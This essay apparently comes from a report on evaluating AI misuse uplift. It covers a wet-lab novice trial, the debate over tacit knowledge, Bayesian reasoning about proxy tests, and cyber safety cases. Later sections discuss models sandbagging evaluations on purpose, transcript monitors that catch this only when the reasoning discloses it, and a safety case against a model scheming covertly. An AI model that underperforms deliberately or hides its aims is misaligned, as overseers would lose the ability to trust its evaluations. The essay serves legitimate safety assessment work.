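Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about radios correctly. A beginner who accepts every answer also scores 60. Another beginner checks each answer with some skill, rejecting half of the 40 wrong answers and only a quarter of the 60 right ones. She keeps 45 right answers and has to answer the 35 rejected questions (20 wrong and 15 right) herself. If she gets 10% of those right, her total is 45 + 3.5 = 48.5, well below the model's score.

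Her checking would have raised her score if she had had a better way to replace the answers she rejected. With a second model that also gets 60% right but makes unrelated mistakes, she would have scored 45 + 21 = 66. In practice, models tend to get the same questions wrong, and about half of the participants with access to models in Zhang and colleagues' study expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

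Deferring to the model is a good strategy on a test because a wrong answer loses only one mark. A beginner who builds a radio from the model's wrong circuit diagram may waste a weekend and all her parts. But when the radio stays silent, she learns that something is wrong, and she would never get that feedback from a written test.

Safeguards can also stop knowledge from reaching the user. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting around the safeguards. This figure comes from an automated reading of participants' written comments, and people may have had trouble without mentioning it. The method was evidently not very accurate, because it also found model refusals in the comments of 22% of the internet-only group, who had no models.

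### Practised users and agents

Many of these losses might disappear as people get better at using models, or as models need less from their users. If so, a model's own score would be a better guide to future misuse than the scores of today's novices.

The evidence that practice helps is weak. OpenAI found that frequent users of language models did no better with GPT-4, though its samples were too small to be conclusive. RAND's highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team that was very experienced with language models. But judging by the chat logs, the team seems to have succeeded by reading academic papers carefully, not through its skill with the model. Only four experts scored the team's plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

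Longer sessions seem to help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models improved over time on most task sets, while people without them hardly improved. Researchers could test the effect of practice directly by having one group practice with models for several weeks and comparing it with first-time users.

The case for agents is stronger. In RAND's cybersecurity work, an agent quickly solved exercises that nearly everyone using a chatbot had failed to solve. Results differed similarly on ABC-Bench's task about suppliers' checks on DNA orders. Zhang and colleagues' novices scored zero on it, with or without models, but the models that Liu and colleagues tested without human help beat the median expert. Some of those models were newer than the ones the novices used, which may account for much of the difference.

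An agent's user still has to set the goal, supply any facts the agent can't find, and judge whether the result is good. How hard that is depends on the task. An agent writing software can run the program to see whether it works, while one advising on a radio relies on its user to report a hum or send a recording. So user errors are likely to matter less and less in cybersecurity, but to remain important for longer wherever a person has to do the work by hand.

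Uplift studies also go out of date quickly. WDBO, a US radio station, reports that Anthropic thinks its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says the evidence is no longer certain for its current models. That judgement concerns people with expertise, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied novices.

Because human trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

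U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. Researchers would estimate the β values from past trials, use the equation to predict uplift for each new model, and run another trial only when the prediction was worrying or needed checking. This would give proxy scores a tested connection to what people can do.

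There are still too few comparable trials to estimate the values well. The connection also seems to vary from test to test. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices matched the average model on the human pathogens test but scored about half as high as the models on the molecular biology test. An equation based on people using chatbots would also probably underestimate the uplift for people using agents.

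## From written instructions to laboratory work

A beginner who gets good advice from a model still has to carry it out, and written tests don't measure whether they can. Almost all the public evidence on whether models help people with laboratory work in biology comes from one 153-person trial, in which the group with models did no better overall than the group with only the internet.

### The Active Site trial

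*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its five tasks used harmless materials but required many of the skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

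After everyone had taken a four-hour course in using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in all. The internet group could watch YouTube, search for papers and read discussion forums, but could not post questions, and the researchers blocked AI tools on the group's computers. The model group could switch between the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

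Participants received a goal for each task but no method. For cell culture, they had to hand in human cells that were still healthy after three rounds of regrowth. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. Two couriers shuffled the samples from both groups before passing them on, so the scientists judging them didn't know which group had produced each one.

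The warm-up task was measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA into a specified sequence (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The last task was measuring a quantity of RNA. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The right-hand column of the table gives the gains they assumed, based on pilot simulations, when deciding how many people to recruit.

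| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Assumed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | +4 points | none stated |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +14 points | +5 points |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −3 points | +27 points |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6 points | +21 points |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +4 points | none stated |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point | +22 points |

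Five people completed the core tasks with the internet alone, and four did so with models. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the difference in cell culture came close. That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues compared several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so these results suggest uplift but do not firmly establish it.

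Models helped most with cell culture and did not help at all with completing the cloning task. The researchers had expected them to help most with cloning, which involves analysing sequences and choosing the right pieces of DNA, and hardly at all with cell culture, which depends on clean technique and a practised eye. The results fit poorly with the simple view that models supply the knowledge and only the handwork remains.

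### Reading the null result

The trial may have found no significant difference only because it was too small. Hong and colleagues had recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting the large gain they had assumed, from 18.8% to 40.4%, but only nine of the 153 people finished. With so few successes, if models had doubled a beginner's odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. If models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

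Other people had also expected a much larger gain. Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions before the results were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The virologists' forecast for the internet group had nothing to do with AI, so they seem to have underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner.

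The trial contradicts the median forecast if we express the gain as a difference in success rates, but not if we express it as a ratio. The forecast was that models would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, which is a ratio of 2.25 and a difference of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast. The interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7, which excludes it. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, we would expect about 21 of the 77 people to have finished, but four did.

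The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn a large share of beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. People who expected this much improvement because models beat experts on written tests were wrong. But the trial provides little evidence about whether models can double a small chance of success, and a doubling could matter if many people were trying.

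To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. In outline, it treats each person's chance of success at a task like this:

log-odds of success = ease of the task + effect of AI access on that task + skill of the person

The method assumes that the effects on the five tasks vary around a shared average, so evidence from one task informs the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, AI access multiplies the success rate by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range.) The probability of any gain is 85.5%. For completing the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, even though the raw ratio was 0.79, because better results on cell culture and virus production raise the estimate.

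Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. It also assumes that the tasks have something in common. If models help people grow cells but mislead them about cloning, the average describes neither task, and anyone who has to do both is still held back by cloning.

The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, such as requesting the right materials. A larger share of the model group reached every step except the final one in cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, reports a lead on 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22, presumably because it divides the tasks more coarsely. The same people appear in all the steps, and nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so an early lead tends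 to persist. The count is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each step were an independent coin toss, in which case a lead on at least 21 of 22 would happen by luck about once in 180,000 times. Hong and colleagues' analysis of progress gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. This suggests that models helped people start the tasks and get partway through them, which could lead to more completions if people had more time.

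Participants who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at the others. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks, as the product rule does, predicts that about 1% of the internet group and 2% of the model group would complete all three, well below the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. But most of those who finished also seem to have been a few able or persistent people, with or without a model. Someone planning an attack would not be a random draw from the population either, so it may be a mistake to focus on the average beginner.

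### Poor benchmarks or unpractised users

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the models' test scores and the laboratory results. One is that experts word the benchmark questions, whereas novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. On this view, a high score shows how useful a model would be to another expert, and evaluators have misread it as showing how useful the model would be to a beginner.

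The participants' chat records give some support to this. Participants readily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author, says in the press article *Bio hazards* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The models made these errors, so better laboratory skills would not have fixed them.

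The other explanation is that the models had the ability but the participants failed to draw it out. Some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although photographing a dish of cells is often the quickest way to find out what is wrong with them. One of the trial's authors points out in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it. If people get better at using models, or other companies build easier tools on top of them, the same models could give more help than they did in 2025.

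People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which seems to count against this second explanation. But the estimate is very imprecise, and someone whose cells keep dying will ask more questions than someone whose cells are thriving, so heavy use may be a sign of trouble as well as a source of help. Hong and colleagues note that both explanations could be true, in which case the benchmarks overstate how much models help untrained people and the trial understates how much they could help practised ones.

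Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them, while participants who had models became less convinced that the models had helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This makes sense for manual work, because a beginner told to "heat the joint until the solder flows" has to guess how long that takes and what flowing solder looks like, and a ten-second video shows both.

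### What the trial stands in for

The trial is much closer to dangerous work than a set of questions is, but it is still a proxy. Active Site says the virus that participants made is generally simpler to build than influenza, for example, and the cloning task was easier than cloning usually is. Participants also did the tasks separately, so someone who had failed to assemble any DNA could still attempt virus production with DNA the researchers supplied. In a real project, the earlier failure would have ended the attempt. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues say the results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project by themselves.

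Other features of the trial probably made success harder than it would be for someone with a serious purpose. Participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions or ask another person for help, and everyone had to stop after eight weeks. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and this pay is a weaker motive than a terrorist would have. In 2025, before any results were available, Ho and Berg warned that laboratory trials could overestimate uplift by providing equipment an attacker would lack, and underestimate it by being too short and using less determined people.

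So somebody still has to judge how well success in the trial predicts success at something dangerous. The forecasters thought the two were closely related. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% when they learned the trial's results. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory only roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, presumably because they thought that much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who are already skilled, or that the trial left out other obstacles. These estimates are opinions that nobody can check.

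### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people who study weapons programmes expected AI models to be of limited help, because they think the hardest part of the work can't be written down. This tacit knowledge includes *somatic* knowledge, the bodily skill that people learn by doing, such as the feel of a good solder joint. It also includes judgement that experienced people use but can't explain, and the shared habits of a team that has worked together for years.

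Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, is one of the best-known supporters of this view. She argues that acquiring the necessary knowledge is the main obstacle to biological weapons, and that scientists pass on much of that knowledge by working together, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. New technology does not remove the obstacle, she argues, because each new tool creates problems that take new expertise to solve. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* adds that organisational problems have hampered states as well as terrorist groups. Kathleen Vogel, another scholar known for stressing tacit knowledge in weapons programmes, sat on the trial's advisory board.

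Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into expertise with weapons. If she is right, proxy questions about neighbouring subjects are weak evidence of hazardous capability, even when the model's answers reflect real knowledge.

An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs makes the case from history. Since the 1980s, commentators have claimed that one technology after another, from DNA synthesis to gene editing, would let untrained people make biological weapons. According to the article, past programmes show that access to technology was not the main obstacle. The programmes struggled to build up and keep tacit knowledge, and to integrate scientific, engineering and organisational work. This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it is weaker evidence about a tool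 that can answer a beginner's questions at every step, which no earlier tool could do.

Brent and McKelvey argue that developers' safety assessments gave false reassurance by treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who, without formal expertise, carried out complex chemical work and made explosives for an attack in 2011. They draw up a list of "elements of success" from this case and from past efforts to document laboratory procedures in writing. The June 2025 version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, includes acquiring materials and performing technical procedures among the elements that a model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus and judged the guidance accurate.

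The Norwegian case shows that someone can do such work without a teacher. It doesn't show how many people could, because those who try and fail at home rarely become case studies. It also concerned chemistry, which doesn't require keeping anything alive. Brent and McKelvey judged the models' instructions accurate, but their argument isn't based on a test of beginners following them at a bench. Hong and colleagues' trial comes closer to such a test, with newer models and a harmless target, and only about one person in twenty in the model group finished. Brent and McKelvey could fairly reply that they were writing about motivated users, and that the trial's eight weeks were a short time.

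The trial doesn't clearly support either side. People who think tacit knowledge is decisive can point to the low success rates and to how much participants valued video over text. But five people completed the core tasks in 156 hours with no teacher and no AI. Over half of the internet group also managed cell culture, whose sterile technique and visual judgement biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge would make the task difficult. The results don't fit the strong claim that such skills pass only from person to person, but they fit well with the weaker claim that most beginners need longer than eight weeks to learn the skills alone, and that a model's written advice shortens the process only a little.

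The two sides may also be using "tacit" in different senses. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, emphasises muscle memory and sense memory, and argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentoring, however much a person or model has read. Ho and Berg answer that not all tacit knowledge is physical, and that expert virologists don't seem to regard bodily skill as a much greater obstacle than others. Experienced workers can often explain what usually goes wrong once somebody asks the right question. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this kind of knowledge, and models do very well on it. A high score should therefore reduce our confidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier, but only for the part that people can put into words.

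In his introduction to an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, Robert Wiblin writes that experts who found reassurance in the need for tacit knowledge had been right so far, but that this reassurance has been "crumbling" since 2025. His evidence includes the Virology Capabilities Test and a project in which scientists used an AI model to design new viruses that infect only bacteria, then built them in a laboratory. Many of the designs worked. The project shows that a model's designs can work in the physical world, but not that a model can replace tacit knowledge, because the scientists who built them already had it.

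### Equipment and supplies

The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which anyone starting from nothing would have to find. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that suitable laboratories are expensive to assemble and run, and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". Developers' evaluations cover this obstacle only marginally. At most, they may include an exercise in planning how to get access, which doesn't test whether someone could get it.

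Suppose that one beginner in ten could set up such a laboratory. A 6% chance of doing the work once inside would then become a 0.6% chance overall. If the model doesn't help people set up the laboratory, the one-in-ten factor is the same for people with and without the model, so the absolute risk falls but the uplift ratio doesn't change. A trial that provides equipment can then still estimate the ratio fairly. It would underestimate the ratio if models also helped people obtain equipment, as when a model tells the radio-builder about a public workshop with free soldering stations.

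Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory through their jobs or studies. For them, the need for equipment hardly reduces the chance of success. But they are likely to have more training than the trial's participants, so the trial's results are a poor guide to how much a model would help them.

Li and colleagues defend testing knowledge despite these obstacles. They argue that equipment may become easier to obtain, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected harm even if the chance of success remains low, because it can make a success more harmful. The second point is true, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made the opposing case when models were much weaker. It stressed that harm requires somebody to physically make, test and release something, and that nobody had a detailed account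 of how access to information changes the risk across all those steps. Its conclusion that models added little to what was on the internet is out of date with respect to models' knowledge, but its complaint about the missing account still seems fair.

Mistakes in physical testing also take longer to discover and are more expensive. A programmer can correct an error and run the program again within seconds, but a person growing cells may wait days to learn that an attempt has failed. Each failure uses up materials, which the researchers replaced in the trial.

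### Laboratory studies of newer models

No published laboratory trial seems to have measured novices using 2026 models. The trial's participants worked mainly with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. They received GPT-5 only in the seventh of eight calendar weeks (day 28 of the 39 sessions by the researchers' count). Hong and colleagues report that earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

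The SecureBio bench checks that Cai mentions show that a model can write a protocol that works, but not that a beginner could follow it. ABC-Bench doesn't involve beginners either. Its human comparison group, according to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, consisted of biologists with doctorates, at least a year's experience of molecular biology and two years of coding. Liu and colleagues' three experiments used a laboratory robot, which removes much of the need for manual skill, but only for someone who has such a robot.

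Developers have supported relevant research. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund Active Site's trial, and Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as saying that it has funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills. Money is probably not the main reason for the lack of newer results. The METR post puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which is only a set of questions. But preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was under way.

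Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat in 2026 would find. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasters gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. They probably agreed so closely more because they had just seen the earlier result than because they knew anything about the newer models. Many of them had given forecasts that were far too high the first time.

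The cloning result is the most likely to have changed. Participants failed at cloning partly because models gave them wrong sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. Recent general models also score well on designing DNA fragments. If participants with models completed the cloning task much more often in a repeat study, the uplift for the whole core sequence could rise sharply, even if their manual skills were no better than those of the 2025 participants.

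## What a high score and a low score each prove

In most proxy tests of hazardous capability, a low score is better evidence that the capability is absent than a high score is that it is present. For example, someone who can't read a circuit diagram is very unlikely to build a radio, but plenty of people who can read one would still fail to build a radio.

### Necessary and sufficient abilities

An ability is *necessary* for a task if nobody can complete the task without it, and *sufficient* if everybody who has it can complete the task. When a proxy test measures a necessary ability, a failure is rule-out evidence, because a model that lacks the ability can't do the dangerous task. A pass is strong rule-in evidence only if the ability is also sufficient, or nearly so. Hardly any proxy ability comes close to being sufficient, because somebody still has to combine the steps, use the model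 well and do any physical work.

According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that proposes an AI safety treaty, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe with respect to that risk, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Li and colleagues give much the same warning about WMDP scores.

Precursor and component knowledge is necessary for some routes to a hazardous goal. Neighbouring knowledge is never necessary, so a low score on neighbouring questions is evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge only because a model with one kind usually has the other.

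Real tests produce percentages, so evaluators also have to choose a pass mark. If they set it low, nearly every dangerous model will pass, so a failure will be strong evidence that a model isn't dangerous, but many harmless models will pass too. Setting it high will exclude most harmless models, but also some dangerous ones.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change a probability:

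P(dangerous, given a pass) = P(pass, if dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a beginner build the forbidden radio. They have an electronics test that a dangerous model passes 98% of the time and a harmless model passes 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, of which 98 would pass and 2 would fail. The other 900 would be harmless, of which 540 would pass and 360 would fail. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 15% (98 of the 638 that pass), while a failure lowers it to about 0.6% (2 of the 362 that fail).

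The next table shows what happens when the pass rates change.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 60% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Too easy | 98% | 95% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Misses some dangerous models | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5.3% |
| Much harder | 70% | 5% | 61% | 3.4% |

The "too easy" test is like a saturated benchmark. Nearly every model passes, so a pass raises the probability that a model has the hazardous capability only from 10% to 10.3%. A failure is also weaker evidence that a model is harmless than it was before, because few harmless models fail.

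The starting probability also matters. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous would raise that estimate to 62% after it passed the original test. Two people can therefore agree about what a test measures, see the same result and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

Nobody knows the true pass rates for any real test, because there is no set of known dangerous models to measure them on. But the example shows that a failure is reassuring only if dangerous models hardly ever fail, and that a pass is alarming only if harmless models rarely pass.

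### How a dangerous model could fail

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a model's failure on a proxy test supports a safety claim only if success on the proxy is "a necessary requirement" for success at the dangerous task, and that developers often can't show this.

A low score can wrongly reassure an evaluator if there is another route to the goal. A beginner who fails a soldering test, for example, may still be able to build the circuit by pushing the parts into a plug-in board. Google DeepMind treated two abilities as necessary for harm when it argued in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It said this would take both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for counterexamples in *Lessons from External Review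 of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update needed no stealth, because it went through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks missed the fault. The crash was an accident, so it doesn't show that a hostile model could get the same access, but it does undermine the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

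A dangerous model may also fail because the evaluators didn't draw out its full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which first succeeded on 5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw. With better supporting software, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them when allowed several. Missing knowledge can also be temporary, since a model may learn what it lacks from a document the user supplies, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did.

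Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. They are right if they mean that a failure never proves inability, but a failure after a serious effort is still evidence of it. For misuse, they require only that evaluators be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do, which is less demanding than finding the model's limit. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further on the task. They lose those advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. Evaluators are also more likely to outdo amateurs than to outdo a government's experts.

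A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Further training on correct examples may bring out an ability the model has been hiding. Barnett and Thiergart object that this can't work for attacks no human has discovered, because there are no examples to train on. The objection matters most for models more capable than their evaluators, and much less for a test of whether a model can help a beginner.

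*Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz on Anthropic's documentation of the model, reports that Anthropic had an AI model check a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for sandbagging and refusals. Some transcripts came from unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and some from a version trained only to be helpful. The check depends on the tested model revealing its intention in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that a model capable enough to be a serious concern would keep doing so.

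A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compares four older models on open-ended versions of WMDP's chemistry questions and on dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests, but o1 was 70–75% accurate on the chemistry questions, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o was about as accurate as o1 and complied with half of the dangerous requests. The refusal rates were therefore a poor guide to what the models knew. If a model could answer 72% of an evaluator's questions but refused all except 12% of them, and the evaluator marked refusals as wrong, it would score about 9%. A user who found a way around the refusals would have a model that could answer 72%.

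### Precursors that arrive too late

Developers also use proxies to predict what their next models will be able to do. They hope a precursor ability will appear well before the dangerous one, giving them time to prepare safeguards. For example, a model that could design amplifiers but not yet receivers would give them early warning.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a precursor ability can fail to warn of a dangerous one. The gap between them may be so short that the dangerous ability appears before the next round of testing. Or an improvement in some underlying ability may produce both at once, in which case the precursor could be strictly necessary and still be useless as a warning. For example, a person needs to see a circuit diagram to follow it, but someone who puts on glasses may gain both abilities at the same moment.

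The time models take to close a given gap in ability can also shrink. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models have exceeded that trend. If a dangerous ability lay two doublings beyond a precursor, the warning time would have fallen from 16 months to about nine.

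A model's failure on a test becomes less reassuring over time, even if the model never changes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that a model might later use other, newer models as tools. If a model took an electronics test before anyone connected it to a circuit simulator, its score is weak evidence of what the two can do together.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to list these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. The list would take little work to write, and even people who oppose stopping development on those grounds could use it to see whether a developer had tested for a lack of knowledge or only recorded refusals.

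### The cyber inability safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a four-level argument that a developer could use to argue that a model is safe, even without safeguards, because it can't enable serious cyberattacks.

1. *Objective.* Releasing the model does not create an unacceptable cyber risk.
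2. *Threat models.* The developer identifies who might attack, how and what. In the worked example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
3. *Proxy tasks.* Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges stand in for finding weaknesses and exploiting them. Each has a pass mark that corresponds to the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice.
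4. *Evaluation.* The developer tests the model alone, with human help, or in a trial with human participants, and finds that it doesn't reach the pass marks.

The argument from a low score is that a model that fails the challenges can't raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, and so doesn't pose an unacceptable risk through this route. Developers start with the threat models that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that can't enable a simple attack probably can't enable a harder one. This reasoning makes sense for a model acting alone but is less convincing for a model with a user, since a beginner may fail because of their own limitations, and an expert might get much more out of the same model.

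The template is useful because each step upwards needs a supporting claim. The developer must show that the challenges resemble real attacks, that the pass marks match what people of different skill levels can do, and that the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues also list reasons these claims might be false, which they call *defeaters*. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on. A state might have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of threat models may have gaps.

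The tests cover only known kinds of attack. For new kinds, the template relies on monitoring after release and on taking the model offline if something goes wrong, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights. Goemans and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say it doesn't guarantee safety.

An argument with many necessary parts also requires high confidence in each part. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of this template. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in every part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%. This assumes the seven doubts are unrelated, and a case with several separate arguments for the same claim could do better. But 95% is not a demanding target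 when the possible harm is catastrophic, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect a complete safety case to be harder to support than this fragment.

The review of DeepMind's safety case, also led by Barrett, shows that confidence tends to drop when conclusions extend from test tasks to actual use. The reviewers asked whether each set of results was more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it, the comparison used in Bayes' rule. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show high-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in actual use. They didn't publish probabilities, because the estimates would have been too subjective.

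### When models pass

An inability argument starts from a failed test, but models now pass many of the tests that developers once used. Goemans and colleagues suggested that developers could draw on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model solved about 100% of Cybench given 30 attempts at each challenge. It quotes Anthropic as saying "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

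Passing Cybench removes one reason to think that Opus 4.6 isn't dangerous, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The AISI ranges provide more direct evidence about later models. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* states that frontier models have now demonstrated advanced cyber capabilities.

Some developers still argue that a model is safe because it can't do certain tasks, but those tasks are now more demanding. In its July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. The claim of inability now covers only new weapons, so it needs harder tests to support it.

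Other arguments for safety don't depend on a model failing a test. Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more advanced than the company's most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks remained low given the protections in place. This is reasonable if the earlier judgement about Mythos Preview was sound, but any mistake in that judgement carries over to Opus 4.8. Four companies have said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, and their case for safety now relies on safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out the separate risk that Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, and relied on a survey of its employees. He agrees with the decision to release the model, but thinks the system for making such decisions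 has broken down.

The right response to a pass depends partly on who has to prove what. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will need to prove that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". A pass on an easy test does very little to help policymakers prove danger, so the model would stay on the market if the burden were theirs. If the developer had to prove safety instead, it would lose its simplest argument and need another, and the model might be kept off the market.

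### Tests that harmless models fail

A pass is informative only if harmless models fail. In the earlier example, passing the "much harder" test raises the probability of danger from 10% to 61%, because only 5% of harmless models pass. But 30% of dangerous models fail it, so a failure leaves a 3.4% chance of danger, compared with 0.6% on the original test. Evaluators therefore need both tests. They could use the easier one to rule out weak models, and run the harder, more expensive one only on models that pass.

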